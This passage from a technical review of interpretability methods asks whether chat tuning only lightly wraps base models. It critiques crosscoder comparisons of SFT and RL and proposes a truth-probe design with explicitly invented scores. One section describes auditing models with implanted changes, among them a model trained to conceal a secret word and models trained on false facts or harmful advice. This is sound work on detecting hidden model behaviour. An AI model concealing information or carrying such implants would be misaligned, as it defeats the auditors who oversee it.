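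To compare training methods, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two models from each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Using crosscoders, they found many latents specific to the supervised models but few specific to the reinforcement-learning models. On a test of common sense, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning largely preserves the base model's representations.

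But only the problems were identical. The supervised models learned to reproduce full solutions by a larger Qwen model, while the reinforcement learning models wrote their own solutions and learned only from whether the final answer was right. Supervised training also used a learning rate 50 times as high. The crosscoders were trained with an L1 penalty, which makes many shared features look specific to one model. Half of their training text was reasoning by another model, and this text probably resembles the supervised models' training data. Shi and colleagues report no runs with a second random seed. Their results are good evidence that these two training recipes affect activations differently, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning in general preserves representations.

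They also tested whether the differences affect the models' answers. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right, and found latents that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model across all five tasks. Setting these latents to zero made that model fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions, and amplifying them in the base model corrected its answers to 12.5% to 56%.

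The selection makes these figures hard to interpret. The base model starts at 0% and the other at 100%, so any disturbance can only move the scores in the predicted direction. On PIQA, which was not used to choose the latents, amplification corrected the answers to 28% and 33% of the questions. Each PIQA question has two options, so a base model that switched to guessing would get about half of them right. Repeating the interventions with randomly chosen latents would show how much of the effect is due to disturbance.

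Laubrock kept more of the training fixed. The two fine-tuning datasets differed only in 2,000 news texts added to one of them, each correctly labelled as human- or AI-written. Adding these examples improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages its answers ranked human and AI texts in the wrong order. Probe results at the positions of the text changed little. The examples therefore seem to have changed mainly how the model turns what it represents into an answer, which fits the thin-wrapper claim for this property.

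### How far implanted changes resemble chat tuning

Nobody has a complete list of what chat tuning changes, so researchers also test their methods on models with a known implanted change. Kassem and colleagues used ten such models, most of them made from chat models. Some were trained on false facts or harmful advice, one was trained to conceal a secret word, and one was trained on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. For each model, they took the three latents most specific to the tuned version and checked them by steering and by reading the texts that activated them most strongly.

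Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant latent in all ten models. An older design with reserved shared latents found one in six, and two BatchTopK versions found one in four or five. The older methods' failures were misses, although the paper calls them false positives. In most models, only the first of the top three latents affected the behaviour, so the other two were false positives. A latent's being specific to the tuned model is therefore not enough to show that it affects the behaviour.

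Adding the latents' directions also worked in the models before the implant. One of these models correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed with the claim after Kassem and colleagues added a latent's direction. Its later layers could already respond to that direction, so the training may have taught the model when to activate it.

These models are poor stand-ins for chat-tuned models, because a narrow implant leaves an unusually strong trace. The 2025 study of false facts covered 33 implanted models. An AI agent received information derived from the activation difference, averaged over the first five tokens of ordinary web texts. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only talk to the models. The method detected little or no trace of broad training in the style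 of chat tuning.

Most of the trace seems to come from training examples that all share one subject. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents no longer reliably identified the subject. Goodfire, an interpretability company, similarly says that experiments on harmful fine-tuning often use data in which every example is bad, while only a small part of real data is.

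An implanted change is therefore more useful for exposing a weak method than for confirming a good one. If a method misses a strong change that researchers implanted, its failure to find anything in a chat model is no evidence that chat tuning is a thin wrapper. A method that detects the implanted change may still miss the many smaller changes that chat tuning makes in different contexts. Testing the method on a series of models with more and more ordinary text in their training data would show how weak a change it can detect.

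### A complete design for the truth probe

One experiment with a truth probe can test all six premises. It uses three checkpoints from a single training pipeline: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the final chat model. Each checkpoint processes the city statements in three formats: plain text, a plain dialogue with the labels "User:" and "Assistant:", and the chat template. The prompt includes either no examples or four, two true and two false. This makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cells. The statement, the question after it and the start-of-text token are the same in every cell.

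In each cell, the researcher reads the activations at the statement's full stop and computes a difference-in-means direction from half of the 1,496 statements. The researcher then tests each of the 18 probes on the other half in all 18 cells, which gives 324 AUC scores. No city should appear in both halves. The experiment needs only about 27,000 short runs, and the scores belong to four groups:

| What differs between fitting and testing | Number of scores | What they measure |
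|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | How readable truth is in that cell |
| Only the checkpoint | 36 | Transfer between weights on the same input |
| Only the prompt | 90 | Transfer between inputs in the same model |
| Both | 180 | A mixture of the two |

A common comparison fits a probe to the base model on plain-text prompts containing four examples, then tests it on the chat model in its template without examples. Suppose this probe scores only 0.78. Both the weights and the prompt changed, so we can't tell from the score whether the weights are responsible. If a probe fit to the chat model on the same plain-text prompts also scores 0.78 when tested on that model in the template without examples, the change of prompt is enough to explain the low score.

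The invented scores below show the pattern for each explanation if it were the only one at work. The chat model's own probes score 0.96 in all six of its cells in every case, so the table gives only the base model's own probes:

| Invented case | Plain, no examples | Plain, four | Dialogue, no examples | Dialogue, four | Template, no examples | Template, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin wrapper | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
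| Deep reshaping | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unfamiliar special tokens | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Unfamiliar kind of text | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Needs examples | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Longer chat activations | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Rotated chat activations | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

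Deep reshaping lowers the base model's score in every cell, while each prompt-related confound leaves some cells unaffected. A study that used only the template without examples would find a gap between the models in four of the seven cases, but only one of those four is deep reshaping.

Three rows are identical, so these scores can't separate a thin wrapper from a change in length or a rotation. To separate them, the researcher applies the base model's probe to the chat model, with plain text and no examples for both. The mapped probe uses a rotation fitted on general text. The last column gives the share of the change in the answer that patching the statement's chat activations into the base model transfers, after correcting for length and rotation:

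| Invented case | AUC of base probe | Accuracy at its old threshold | AUC of mapped probe | Share transferred by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin wrapper | 0.95 | 88% | 0.95 | 5% |
| Longer chat activations | 0.95 | 62% | 0.95 | 5% |
| Rotated chat activations | 0.55 | 54% | 0.95 | 5% |
| Deep reshaping | 0.70 | 64% | 0.70 | 80% |

Longer activations lower only the accuracy at the old threshold, and mapping the probe corrects for a rotation. If only the truth direction had changed, each model's own probe would still score 0.96, but the mapped probe would fail.

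Patching matters most when probes trained separately on each model score differently. Suppose the probe score rises from 0.75 in the base model to 0.96 in the chat model, but patching activations at the statement transfers only 5% of the change in the answer. The chat model then represents truth more clearly at the statement, but this explains little of why its answers changed. The researcher should repeat the patch at later positions before concluding that the clearer representation has no effect on the answers.

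The supervised checkpoint shows when a change happened. If its scores match the chat model's, the later training stages probably changed this property little. Continuing the base model's pretraining on ordinary text would add a fourth checkpoint and six cells, and a second seed for the supervised stage would add six more cells.

With 748 test statements, half of them true, an AUC of 0.96 has a standard error of about 0.007, so a difference of less than 0.02 between two such scores could easily be chance. Even if nothing had changed, about 16 of 324 tests at the 5% level would look significant. The researcher should therefore choose a few comparisons in advance, such as base against chat, both on plain text and in the template.

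Real results will probably combine several of these cases. A base model may both need examples and be unfamiliar with dialogue, which would lower its scores in five of its six cells. The sixth, plain text with four examples, avoids both problems. If the base model's own probe matches the chat model's there, its low scores elsewhere are weak evidence for deep reshaping. If a clear gap remains there, neither problem can explain it, and patching can test whether the gap affects the answer.
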